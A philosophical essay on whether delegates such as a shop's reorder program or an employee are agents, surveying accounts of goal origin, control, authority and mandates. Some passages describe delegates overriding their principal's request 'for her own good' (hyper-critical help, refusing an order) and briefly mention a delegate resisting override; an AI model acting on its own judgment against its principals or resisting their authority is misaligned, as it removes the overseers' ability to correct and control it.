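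Terminal adoption seems to conflict with the second condition, that an autonomous agent adopts a goal only to achieve one of its own. The two are compatible if Ben's own goals can include Ada's happiness. Castelfranchi probably means this, since he insists that "autonomous" does not mean "selfish". But then the condition rules out very little for beings like Ben, because almost any reason for helping somebody could count as one's own goal.

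The planning program doesn't adopt Ada's goal in Castelfranchi's sense, because it has no beliefs about what she wants. His slides sort goals by origin. Goals that someone writes into a system from outside come under the heading "inborn/given", with the comment that they involve no real choice and no "adoption". The same heading includes goals that a designer builds in and goals due to evolution.

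So Ada's hunger and the program's interest in profit belong to the same class. If Ada's hunger is her own although she never chose it, the program's goal may be its own although someone gave it that goal. Castelfranchi could say that Ada also has goals she learned, adopted or worked out, and that she can weigh her hunger against them. This is true, but it concerns what she does with the goals she was born with, and a program might do the same with the goals it started with.

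### Generating goals from other goals

Perhaps an agent doesn't have to generate all its goals. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on a book by Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, requires only that an autonomous agent be able to generate new goals as means to goals it already has. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* similarly distinguishes original goals, which come to a system from outside, from derivative goals, which the system produces from the original ones.

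The program easily meets the requirement to generate means. It starts with the goal of profit and works out that it needs 70 bags by Friday, so it must order them by Wednesday. But the book also requires that the goals it starts from be its own, and whether the program is autonomous depends on that. Requiring the program to have generated its first goal wouldn't settle whether that goal is its own, because it would have had to generate the goal on some basis, and we would then have to ask whether that basis was its own.

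The same problem affects more ambitious systems. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes a shift in artificial intelligence from systems that optimise objectives set from outside to systems that can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. Suppose someone upgrades Ada's program so that after a year it stops pursuing profit and pursues the shop's reputation instead. If the program had a standard by which reputation was the better goal, we can ask who supplied that standard. If it had none, the change was arbitrary, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary change would make the program more self-governing than before.

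People don't generate all their own goals either. Ben may have chosen his career because he values security, and he may value security because his parents were often out of work, but if he keeps tracing his reasons back, he reaches a preference that he didn't choose. Anyone who thinks agency depends on where goals come from has to allow some preferences that the agent did not generate, and then explain why Ben's are acceptable and the program's are not.

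### Agendas that someone else designed

Franklin and Graesser avoid the problem by allowing the starting point to come from anywhere. Their definition requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", but they explain that this agenda may consist of evolved drives, as in people and animals, or of goals that another agent designed in, as in software. Ada's program can therefore have its own agenda even though Ada supplied every item on it.

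"Own" then has little to do with where the agenda came from. It seems to mean only that the agenda guides the system without anyone having to operate it, since they also require that no other entity has to feed the system input or interpret and use its output. A map has no agenda in this sense, although a driver may use the map to pursue her own.

Franklin and Graesser apply the same standard to the parts of an agent, so an agent's subroutines need not be agents themselves. The planning program may contain code that takes last month's sales and returns a forecast, but this code, like the payroll program, isn't an agent.

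But they also hold that an agent can contain smaller agents, or subagents. One of their examples is Herbert, a robot whose control system has several layers, each of which senses and acts to perform its own task. Another is Sumpy, a program that runs in a computer's file system. One part of Sumpy wanders through the files, one compresses them, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the system is busy. Each part runs continuously, has its own access to information and commands, and has a simple agenda, so Sumpy is both one agent and a group of four.

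Some layered systems do not divide this way. Franklin and Graesser report a distinction between horizontal layers, which can each sense and act, and vertical layers, where only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. A vertical layer is unlikely to be a subagent because it lacks senses, actions or both.

If Franklin and Graesser are right, a delegate can be part of a larger agent and still be an agent itself. Ada's shop might use one process to monitor the shelves and order flour, and another to monitor the queue and open a second till. Each process would count as an agent, even though someone else chose its agenda and both serve the same shop.

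### Norms that come from self-maintenance

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defend the stronger form of the view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They think that most definitions of an agent take for granted the very features that need explaining, such as where the system ends and what counts as success for it. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, marks the boundary between it and its surroundings.
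- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and is not just pushed around by them.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms, so that what it does can succeed or fail by the system's own standards.

On their definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an example. Its chemical processes use the sugar to rebuild the cell wall and the other parts that keep those processes going. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, the processes stop and the bacterium dies. So sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone thinks it is.

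By contrast, a thermostat set to 20 degrees lasts just as long if the house stays at 12, although the cold house is a failure for the householder. Similarly, a week of losses is bad by Ada's standards but does nothing to the planning program.

We could try to give the program something to lose by having Ada switch the computer off for good if the shop loses money for six months. The program would then keep running only if it made a profit. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably still not count it as an agent, because making a profit doesn't build or repair the program. Ada keeps it running under a rule that she could change tomorrow, whereas the bacterium's dependence on sugar doesn't come from anyone's rule.

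This version is more about what a system's activity does for the system now than about where a goal originated. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, intending it to eat sugar, sugar would be good for it just as it is for any other bacterium. A machine could also qualify if it produced and maintained itself, since the definition is not restricted to living things.

The account also doesn't exclude delegates in general. A sheepdog may work all day for a farmer, but it is still an organism that keeps itself alive, and so an agent. The same is true of Ben. The account excludes Ada's program because the program doesn't keep itself alive, not because it serves Ada.

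People who act against their own survival are a harder case for the account. A hunger striker seems to be as clearly an agent as anyone, but her refusal to eat doesn't sustain her body. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that she is an agent because she is a self-maintaining being, even if this action harms her, or that she sustains something other than her metabolism, such as a way of life. If they give the first answer, they accept that an agent can pursue goals unrelated to keeping itself going. The second answer makes "sustaining itself" so broad that we would need to check whether a sufficiently complicated program sustains something too.

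### Dennett's hibernation robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenges the idea that designed goals are second-hand. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until then. The capsule needs energy and protection for hundreds of years, and the sleeper can't supervise it.

One plan is to put the capsule in a good place and leave it there. But then it can't move if its energy supply fails or somebody wants the site. The other plan is to put it inside a large robot that can look for energy and get away from danger. The sleeper can't foresee what the robot will meet, and other robots carrying other sleepers may compete for the same supplies. So the robot must be able to assess new situations, make its own plans, and work out when to cooperate with another robot and when to distrust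 it.

The robot will therefore form many goals that its owner never thought of. Some may take decades to carry out, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might talk it into giving up its mission. Yet everything it does derives from its owner's single purpose of staying alive until the twenty-fifth century.

Philosophers such as John Searle distinguish original intentionality, the power of our own thoughts to be about things, from the derived intentionality of artefacts, whose states are about things only because of what people intend or do with them. Dennett was arguing against the claim that the robot's "beliefs" and "plans" have only derived intentionality, however clever the robot becomes.

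Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot respond to events quickly, so in the course of evolution they came to build bodies with brains, which make plans on the spot. If the robot's purposes are really its owner's, then by the same reasoning ours are really our genes'. Dennett concludes that people have only derived intentionality too, and that this was never the inferior kind that Searle supposed. (He also has a general theory of when we should describe a system as having beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance.)

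For the question of whose goals a delegate pursues, the argument becomes:

1. The robot's goals derive from its owner's need to survive.
2. Human goals derive in the same way from the survival of genes.
3. Human beings have goals of their own.
4. So a goal can derive from something else's ends in this way and still be one's own.

A defender of the origin view will probably dispute the second premise by arguing that a goal is second-hand only if it comes from another agent that intended to pass it on. The robot's owner thought about the future and wanted the robot to protect her, whereas genes have no desires and natural selection has no foresight. On this view, our goals have a causal history, but no principal had them before us.

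This difference is real, and it explains why it seems odd to say that Ada eats on behalf of her genes. But it is doubtful that having goals of one's own depends on it. Parents often deliberately pass goals on to their children, and a woman whose father raised her to love chess still loves chess. Suppose an accident at a scrapyard produced a second robot, identical to the first, with a sleeping stowaway inside. The two robots would plan, bargain and make mistakes in the same way. If only the designed robot lacked goals of its own, having goals of one's own would make no difference to anything a system could do. Similarly, if we learned that a god had designed people to want what they want, we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever acted.

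The argument shows that a designer's involvement isn't a good enough reason to deny that the robot is an agent. It does not show that the robot is one, because someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that a machine can have goals. The owner's hibernation also matters to the comparison with Ada. The owner decides nothing while hibernating, so if the choice of route is anyone's decision, it is the robot's.

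### Ann and Beth

Dennett's robot only ever had goals that follow from its design. Replacing goals that somebody already has may be more disturbing. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth works less, because she has thought carefully about her life for many years and values many other things more than philosophy.

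Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. After persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann work so hard, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and remove any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth then works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. When she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it, because she now judges it by Ann's values.

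Ann and Beth now have the same psychology in every respect that seems relevant. But Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in living as she does, while Beth is not. If so, autonomy depends partly on a person's history. He thinks Beth lacks autonomy because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. If a friend had argued her into working harder, she could have considered his reasons and rejected them.

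Harry Frankfurt argued for the opposite view before Mele wrote. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from desires about which first-order desire should move one to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, while a willing addict is content for it to do so. Frankfurt thought responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with the desire that moves her, and in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975) he added that how she came to identify with it is irrelevant.

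He kept this view when critics raised cases of manipulation. In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, he accepted that a manipulator might give someone a new character, and that this person would be responsible for what she then did. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or other people's designs.

Frankfurt would therefore say that Beth's new values are hers, since she endorses them wholeheartedly. The obvious objection is that the dean's team produced her endorsement too, so it can't show which desires are her own, which is what Frankfurt needs it to show. Frankfurt can answer that Ann's endorsement also has causes she didn't choose, such as a strict school or a naturally obsessive temperament. Mele can accept this and reply that these causes helped to form Ann's capacity to judge her own values, whereas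 the dean overrode a capacity Beth already had.

Mele seems to have the better explanation of what went wrong for Beth. The dean seriously wronged her, and she would have said so at the time. But Frankfurt could agree that the dean wronged her and still hold that the woman who exists afterwards has the values she appears to have.

Despite their disagreement, both philosophers would count Beth as an agent. They would say that she intentionally plans articles, writes them and turns down invitations to have more time. If she misses a friend's funeral to finish a chapter, they may disagree about whether to blame her, but only because both assume that missing it was something she did. Ben would likewise still be an agent if brainwashers made him care only about Ada's profit. We might say that he was no longer autonomous, and that Ada should answer for what he does if she hired the brainwashers,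 but telephoning the supplier would still be something he did.

The case also gives little reason to deny the planning program autonomy because of its history. Mele objects that somebody bypassed Beth's control over her values, but the program had no values and no such control when its designer wrote the goal. If the program lacks autonomy, a better explanation is that it cannot assess its goal. That explanation concerns the program's current abilities, so it would apply equally to any program with the same abilities, whatever its history.

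Frankfurt himself didn't require endorsement for action. He thought that animals and very young children have no desires about which of their desires should move them, and he called such beings wantons. They aren't persons in his sense, but they still act. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he compares a spider walking across the floor with one whose legs move in a similar pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is walking. Evolution gave it all its goals, and it has presumably never endorsed them, but it guides the movement of its own legs.

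## The view that control and authority decide

Frankfurt's second spider doesn't count as walking, because the boy controls its legs. Some writers think that control matters in a similar way when one party acts for another. On their view, what matters is who controls the pursuit of profit now, regardless of whether the planning program got its interest in profit from Ada, a designer or an accident.

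"Control" here can mean either a delegate's control over whether it acts when its principal asks it to, or the principal's retained authority, which is a continuing right to revoke or override what the delegate does on her behalf. Both can exist at once. Ben decides whether to come in on Saturday, and Ada can still cancel his orders or dismiss him.

### Objects and agents in software

Many programs consist of objects, which bundle data with methods, the procedures that work on that data. Suppose one object in Ada's software records how many bags of flour she has and includes a method for reserving some of them. The programmer can make the number private, so that no other part of the software can change it directly. But other parts need to reserve flour, so the method has to be public, and they can call it whenever they like. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research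 and Development*, conclude that an object controls its own state but not its own behaviour.

An agent, as they define it, controls both. Their slogan is "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." If Ada's program asks the mill's ordering agent for 70 bags, the mill's agent can refuse because a hotel has offered more. The agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it, whereas with objects the caller decides.

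Jennings and colleagues also explain why programmers seldom mind that objects have to obey. One team usually designs all the objects in a system, so we can assume that they share a goal. If different organisations build the parts, what suits one part may harm another, so each part needs to be able to refuse. Even a delegate with exactly Ada's goals may need to be an agent, because it could have a reason to refuse her if it knows something that she doesn't. If the stockroom roof is leaking and Ada hasn't noticed, a delegate that cares only about her profit should turn down her request for 70 bags.

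On their account, an agent must control its own behaviour and also be flexible, which means that it responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative, and interacts with others when this is useful. They count a thermostat as autonomous but not as an agent, because it isn't flexible. Franklin and Graesser didn't require flexibility, and counted the thermostat as an agent.

Whether the planning program is an agent therefore depends partly on how Ada installs it. If it runs only when her spreadsheet calls it, it is an object, however well it plans. If it runs continuously and determines when to order and which requests to carry out, it may be an agent.

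Jennings and colleagues concede that a programmer can put a decision inside a method. The method for reserving flour could first check whether Ada needs the flour for something more important, and reserve nothing if she does. They reply that this kind of autonomy is not part of the basic object-oriented model. That is true of the style of programming, but we want to classify a particular program. The concession also suggests that the real difference between objects and agents is whether the response to a request includes a decision about it, not whether something has to run. The revised method still has to run when something calls it, much as Ben can't help hearing Ada's request.

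### Levels of delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, treat control as a matter of degree. On their account, Ada delegates to Ben when she makes his action part of her own plan. They define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. Delegation is closed if Ada specifies the action completely, and open if she specifies it only in part or specifies only the result. Her three ways of ordering flour run from closed to open.

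| Delegate | What Ada specifies | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | When to order and how much | Nothing |
| Planning program | That its orders should maximise profit | When to order and how much |
| Ben | That the shop should make a profit | When to order, how much, and whether ordering is the best way to help |

The delegate's autonomy also depends on who checks its work. Ada can count the flour herself, ask her accountant to count it, leave the counting to Ben, or skip the check. She could let Ben make every decision about flour and still count the bags each night. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a principal gives a delegate more autonomy from her if she specifies less of the task, hands over or gives up more of the checking, or leaves the delegate more decisions.

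They use "executive autonomy" more narrowly than Castelfranchi did in his earlier paper, to mean only carrying out a plan that someone else has specified. They call choosing the plan "planning autonomy", and they leave goal autonomy out of their account. The formula has only executive autonomy, while the planning program also has planning autonomy.

A delegate that can plan may depart from its instructions for the principal's own good. Suppose Ada tells Ben to order 50 bags of white flour from the usual mill for Friday. He might give her several levels of help:

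- Literal help: he orders the 50 bags.
- Overhelp: he orders them, and also the yeast that she will need to use them.
- Critical help: he gets the 50 bags from another mill, because the usual one can't deliver by Friday.
- Critical overhelp: he gets the flour from the other mill and orders the yeast as well.
- Hyper-critical help: he orders nothing, because he has heard that roadworks will keep customers away and thinks that Ada should close for the week.

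Ben has no selfish reason to disobey in any of these cases. So a delegate may refuse its principal's request for the principal's own sake, which the slogan about money leaves out. Ada might still object, either because she knows the other mill's flour is no good or because she thinks the decision wasn't Ben's to make. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that there is a trade-off, since the better a delegate is at solving problems by itself, the less likely it is to do exactly what its principal expected.

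These levels measure how much a delegate decides, but don't include a point at which it becomes an agent. Delegation, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, also doesn't always involve authority. In weak delegation, one party takes advantage of what another will do anyway. Ada might decide not to buy an outside light because the café next door leaves its own on all night. The café's owner may not know that she relies on him, and she has no right to make him keep it on.

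### Hobbes's authors and actors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explains what authority adds. An actor, in his sense, is someone who speaks or acts for another person, and the author is the person who owns what the actor says and does. Authority is the right to do an action, and an actor has it when the person who holds that right has given permission. If Ben signs a contract with the mill on Ada's authority, it binds her as though she had signed it herself. If she authorised him to spend up to £1,000 but he signs for £5,000, the contract doesn't bind her, because she is not its author.

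Hobbes's kind of ownership applies to actions, not to goals. If Ben thinks the contract is a mistake and signs it only because Ada told him to, the contract is still Ada's. Hobbes therefore doesn't have to decide whether the goal behind the signature was also Ben's.

The authority can also come from someone other than the party whose interests the actor serves. Hobbes says that a hospital or a bridge can have a representative, but its owners or governors have to give the authority because it can't. Similarly, a trustee may take her goal from a baby's interests and her authority from a court, so knowing where a delegate's goal came from doesn't tell us who authorised the delegate to pursue it.

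Hobbes wanted above all to explain political authority. He thought that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does and cannot later withdraw that authority. On his account, then, the sovereign acts for them even though they keep no authority over him. If acting for somebody requires that they can dismiss you, then Hobbes's sovereign doesn't act for his subjects, and Hobbes was wrong to say that they author the sovereign's actions.

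### Employees, contractors and instruments

Common-law courts have traditionally used control to distinguish employees from independent contractors. In *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), the English judge George Bramwell described a servant as someone subject to his master's command about how he does his work. A contractor agrees to produce a result and chooses how to produce it. Ada can tell Ben how to stack the flour, so if he carelessly drops a sack on a customer, the customer can normally sue her. If a plumber comes to mend a tap and floods the café next door, Ada is usually not liable.

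The right to control the work matters most, so Ben is still an employee even if Ada never tells him how to stack anything. Courts now also consider factors such as who provides the tools and who bears the financial risk, partly because employers often couldn't tell skilled employees, such as surgeons, how to do their jobs.

The test determines who else is responsible for what Ben does. If Ada controls him closely, she is answerable for his action, but it is still his action, and the customer can sue him as well as her.

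The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, makes retained authority part of the definition of agency. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to her control, and both must consent. The principal can normally revoke the agent's authority, even if doing so breaches a contract. A comment in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so Ada's program could not be her agent in law, however much she left to it. But the legal definition covers only persons, so we can't infer much from it about whether the program acts.

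Criminal lawyers sometimes class a human being as an instrument too. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison with her own hand.

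This is the doctrine of innocent agency. It applies when someone brings about a crime through a person who cannot be guilty of it, for example because that person is a young child or doesn't know the facts. If the nurse had known what was in the bottle and still given it to the baby, she would have been the murderer and the mother her accomplice.

But suppose the nurse had believed the mother and given the baby the dose. The law would have treated her as an instrument of the murder. She would still have acted, because she would have intentionally given the baby what she took to be medicine, though she would not have intentionally poisoned it. So a person can be an instrument in a crime and still be an agent in what she knowingly does. If Ada sends Ben to collect flour that he wrongly believes she has bought, she may be stealing it through him, but he still intentionally collects it.

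### Ludwig on proxies

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives a more general account in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014). His main example is a company spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, the company announces something, although most of its members are not announcing anything. This is a problem for Ludwig, who thinks that a group does something only if all its members contribute to it.

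He answers that being a spokesperson is a status function, a role that somebody or something has only because people accept that it does. A banknote is money for the same kind of reason. The company's members contribute to the announcement by helping to sustain the arrangement under which the spokesperson's words count as the company's. When she speaks, her action therefore expresses their agency as well as her own.

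In the shop, Ben's signature can count as Ada's agreement to buy flour, but the signing is still Ben's action. The account works best for actions that depend on convention, such as buying, promising and announcing. It works less well for eating, because Ben can't relieve Ada's hunger by eating a loaf on her behalf.

It doesn't follow that every proxy is an agent. Ada and the mill could agree that a message from her reorder formula counts as an order from her, and the formula would then commit her to buying flour just as Ben does. Similarly, a vending machine sells crisps for its owner. Ludwig's account explains how an action can belong to both the delegate and the principal, but we need another reason to think the delegate acts at all.

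### Revocable mandates

Some recent writers on artificial intelligence also define delegation by authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) says that a user who lets software operate her account has a right to delegate that is revocable, limited in scope and exercised in her name. If she could not revoke it, the arrangement would start to resemble giving the account away. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation partly by the transfer of authority and responsibility, and normally uses the word only for tasks more complex than those a subroutine would handle.

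Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, develops the idea furthest, in a theoretical paper that reports no experiments. He separates two questions. One is whether a system is an agent at all, which requires at least partial versions of five things:

- It perceives its situation.
- It has standing commitments.
- It assesses what matters in the situation.
- It selects its behaviour within constraints.
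- It revises all this in the light of what happens.

The other question is whether anyone holds a mandate over the system. A mandate is a record of what the system may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates it by authorising the system, and can revoke it. The two questions give four possibilities.

| | Someone holds a mandate | Nobody holds a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the minimum for an agent | Delegated agent | Autonomous agent |
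| Does not meet it | Delegated system | Unmandated system |

Ben is a delegated agent while he is at work. A thermostat is a delegated system because whoever sets the temperature gives it a task and can change or cancel that task, but the thermostat doesn't assess anything. A thermostat still running in an abandoned house would presumably be an unmandated system. The planning program might be a delegated agent, depending for instance on whether it revises its forecasts when they turn out to be wrong.

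This classification does not depend on where a goal came from. If Ada gives the program the goal of profit and keeps the right to change that goal, the program is delegated. If she gives up that right altogether, the program becomes autonomous, even though it pursues the same goal by the same methods. A so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip.

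Ferreira distinguishes holding a mandate from owning the system. An owner may be able to switch a machine off without having authority over how it behaves while on. So an autonomous agent can have an owner, and the company that runs a delegated agent need not be the principal the agent serves.

A delegate with a mandate can pass on some of its authority but can't increase it. If Ada lets Ben spend £1,000 a week, he can let Cleo spend £300 of it but not £1,200. Ferreira also measures how far a delegate falls short of its mandate. He calls this agency loss:

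L = V(b′) − V(b\*)

Here b\* is what the delegate does, b′ is the best action its authority allows, and V is the value of each by the standards of the mandate. Suppose Ada authorises orders of up to 100 bags and values them by profit. If the best permitted order would earn £1,400 and the program's order earns £1,000, the loss is £400. If the program orders 150 bags and earns £2,000, the formula would give a loss of −£600, which would count exceeding its authority as a gain. Ferreira therefore applies the formula only to permitted actions and counts the order for 150 bags as a violation.

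The case of the retired technician is harder for him. Suppose that nobody can cancel the program's orders either. Ada keeps the right to override the program but has lost the power to do so. If the right is enough, the program is still delegated, although nobody can stop it ordering flour. If she also needs the power, it became autonomous on the day the technician retired, without any change in how it works. (Retained authority is also of little use if the delegate resists, and whether it has a reason to resist depends on its goals.)

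Either answer is acceptable if we are asking under whose authority the program acts, because that authority can change without any change in the program, just as a woman can become an aunt when her sister has a child. But it would be strange if a change in authority alone made the program an agent. Ferreira avoids this result by deciding separately whether something is an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) also leaves authority out of the definition of an agent, because authority belongs to the relationship between the agent and its principal.

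Foster's slogan is that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He describes a range from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and planners, to systems that work out new courses of action without a complete model of their task. He calls only the last kind agents. By this standard, Ada's formula isn't an agent because it is a fixed procedure. The planning program isn't one either, whoever has authority over it, if it relies on a model of the shop that its designers built in advance.

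### A delegate that never refuses

Control over one's own actions is a better criterion than retained authority for whether a delegate is an agent. But it is not obvious what this control requires. Suppose Dan has worked for Ada for 20 years and has never refused a request. There are at least two possible explanations. He might be willing to refuse some requests, such as to sell mouldy bread, but she has never made one like that. Or he might be so devoted to her that he would do whatever she asked.

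In the first case, Dan clearly decides whether to do as Ada asks. He has agreed every time only because her requests have been reasonable. He is like a program that checks every request and has so far accepted them all.

In the second case, nothing prevents Dan from refusing, but no request would lead him to do it. A program might be similar if it could refuse unacceptable requests but its programmer had set the check so that every request passed. This program doesn't seem to decide anything. The fact that Dan would refuse if he stopped being devoted to Ada may not show that he decides, since the program would also refuse if someone changed the check.

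A better reply is that Dan's devotion may depend on what he learns about Ada. He might start refusing her requests if he found out that she had been stealing from his pension, whereas nothing the program could discover would change its check. If Dan's devotion does depend on what he learns, he has a kind of control that the program lacks, although no single request would reveal this.

If even the theft wouldn't change Dan's mind, he would have as little control as the program over whether to serve Ada. But he would still be the one finding suppliers, driving the van and working out what to do when it broke down. Frankfurt made a related point in 1969. He imagined a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that somebody else would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still did it, and Frankfurt thought he could be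 responsible for it.

Being able to refuse isn't sufficient for agency either. A vending machine rejects bent coins, and a program that turned down one request in ten at random would refuse more often than Ben does. The ability to refuse is some evidence that a delegate assesses what its principal asks of it, but a delegate that cannot refuse a task can still be an agent in how it carries out the task.

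### People under orders

The psychologist Stanley Milgram thought that people who obey orders can come to experience themselves as instruments. In his experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to increase the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks weren't real. In the best-known version, participants could hear his recorded protests from another room. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) recounts that 65% went all the way to 450 volts.

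Milgram eventually explained his results by proposing that people can switch from acting autonomously to an "agentic state", in which they carry out an authority's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. The name is confusing because it uses "agent" to mean someone who acts for another, while people in this state feel less like agents in the sense of acting autonomously.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival explanation called engaged followership. They argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research was worthwhile. *Shock Treatment* (2015) supports this with historical work on Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi extermination camps. Recent studies suggest that he believed in what he was doing and showed initiative, although historians once portrayed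 him as a thoughtless bureaucrat. If Haslam and Reicher are right, obedient participants had adopted the experimenter's goal as their own, and were not merely carrying it out as Milgram's account of the agentic state holds.

Participants' responses to the experimenter's instructions give some support to Haslam and Reicher. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases. The first three were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and the last was an order that told participants they had no choice. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that the requests generally worked and the order always led to refusal. We would expect the opposite from people who saw themselves as tools of the experimenter's will.

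Grzyb and Dolinski nevertheless defend Milgram. They argue that a polite request from someone in authority can feel like an order, and that the fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time. They also object that participants' distress doesn't fit the idea of willing followers. In one often cited version of the experiment, 62.5% obeyed to the end, but social psychologists who read a description of it judged that participants would identify more with the victim than with the experimenter.

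*Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) reports four online studies in which people's willingness to follow harmful instructions depended partly on how they saw the cause they were helping. This is evidence for Haslam and Reicher's view, though following instructions on a website is very different from giving electric shocks to a man shouting in the next room.

Milgram's fully obedient participants said the experimenter was only slightly more responsible than they were. This suggests that they still saw their actions as their own, but they gave these answers afterwards, when they may have felt guilty or wanted to make a good impression.

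*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) uses an indirect measure to try to avoid this problem. People tend to judge an action and its result to be closer together in time when the action is voluntary. Participants therefore pressed a key, heard a sound and estimated the interval between them. A longer estimate is supposed to indicate a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions.

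The participants worked in pairs and took turns harming each other. In one experiment they could gain money by taking it from their partner, and in another by giving their partner a painful electric shock. They first chose freely on each trial whether to do it. Then the experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do. In both experiments, participants gave longer estimates when they were under orders. The money experiment had 42 participants and an effect size of 0.5, meaning the average change in a person's estimates was half the standard deviation of those changes.

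Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, repeated the experiment about money online, with recorded orders and a fictitious victim who never took a turn. Half the participants followed orders before choosing freely, in case the sequence affected the results, but it didn't. Participants' estimates averaged 348 milliseconds when they chose freely and 370 milliseconds when they followed orders, a statistically significant but small difference of about 6%. Akyüz and colleagues didn't check whether participants believed they were taking a real person's money.

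A change of this size looks more like a weakening of the sense of agency than a switch to a different state. It is also a change in how an action feels. Participants under orders still understood the instruction and pressed the right key, so they were agents at least in the sense that the nurse would have been if she had given the baby the dose.

The sense of agency that people lose when they follow orders does not seem to pass to whoever gives the orders, either. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who delivered shocks, and a victim. The agents' sense of agency fell when they followed orders, and the commanders' was lower when they gave orders than when they delivered the shocks themselves.

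## The view that a shared goal makes principal and delegate one agent

Ada keeps the right to overrule her delegates because they might do something she doesn't want. But suppose she and the planning program have the same utility function, so that they rank every lottery alike. She would then overrule the program only when she had information it lacked, and doing so would be an improvement by the program's own utility function. One might conclude that Ada and the program are a single agent with parts in two places.

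The best argument for this view starts from the premise that we distinguish agents mainly to explain what happens when their goals conflict. Ben has a contract because he wants things that Ada doesn't, and her customers haggle because they want lower prices. If two parties always want the same thing, they have nothing to bargain over, and neither has a reason to threaten or bribe the other. So a theory that treats them as one decision-maker should make the same predictions as a theory that treats them as two, and it is simpler. Similarly, we don't count Ada's hands as two agents when she kneads dough, although each does something different.

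The weak point is the claim that the two theories make the same predictions. Economists, game theorists and engineers have studied groups whose members share a single payoff, and their results show where the claim holds and where it fails.

### Teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs, but who control different things and may act on different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and game theory.

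In a simple team problem, x is the state of the world, and each member i observes a signal yᵢ about it. The member follows a decision rule αᵢ, which gives an action for every signal she might receive. All members get the same payoff, u, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The problem is to choose the rules together so as to maximise

E[u(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ))]

A team has one function to maximise, however many members it has, so it looks very much like a single agent who can't bring all her information to one place.

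Radner's definition requires common beliefs as well as common interests. Suppose a large order of flour earns £1,000 if a festival takes place and £100 if it doesn't, while a small order earns £500 either way. Ada and the program both aim to maximise average profit. Ada thinks the festival is 80% likely, so she values the large order at £820 and prefers it. The program estimates the chance at 20%, which makes the large order worth £280, so it chooses the small one. Each has a reason to overrule the other, although they have the same utility function. So the one-agent view must also assume at least that the two parties would agree about the probabilities if they had the same information.

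### Dividing one player into several agents

Team theory treats several people almost as one decision-maker, whereas the game theorist Reinhard Selten treated one person as several. Selten's (1975) *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* introduced the agent normal form of a game. The ordinary normal form lists each player's complete plans, which cover every situation in which she might have to choose. Selten considered the ordinary form inadequate because it can't show whether a plan would still make sense in situations the players don't expect to reach.

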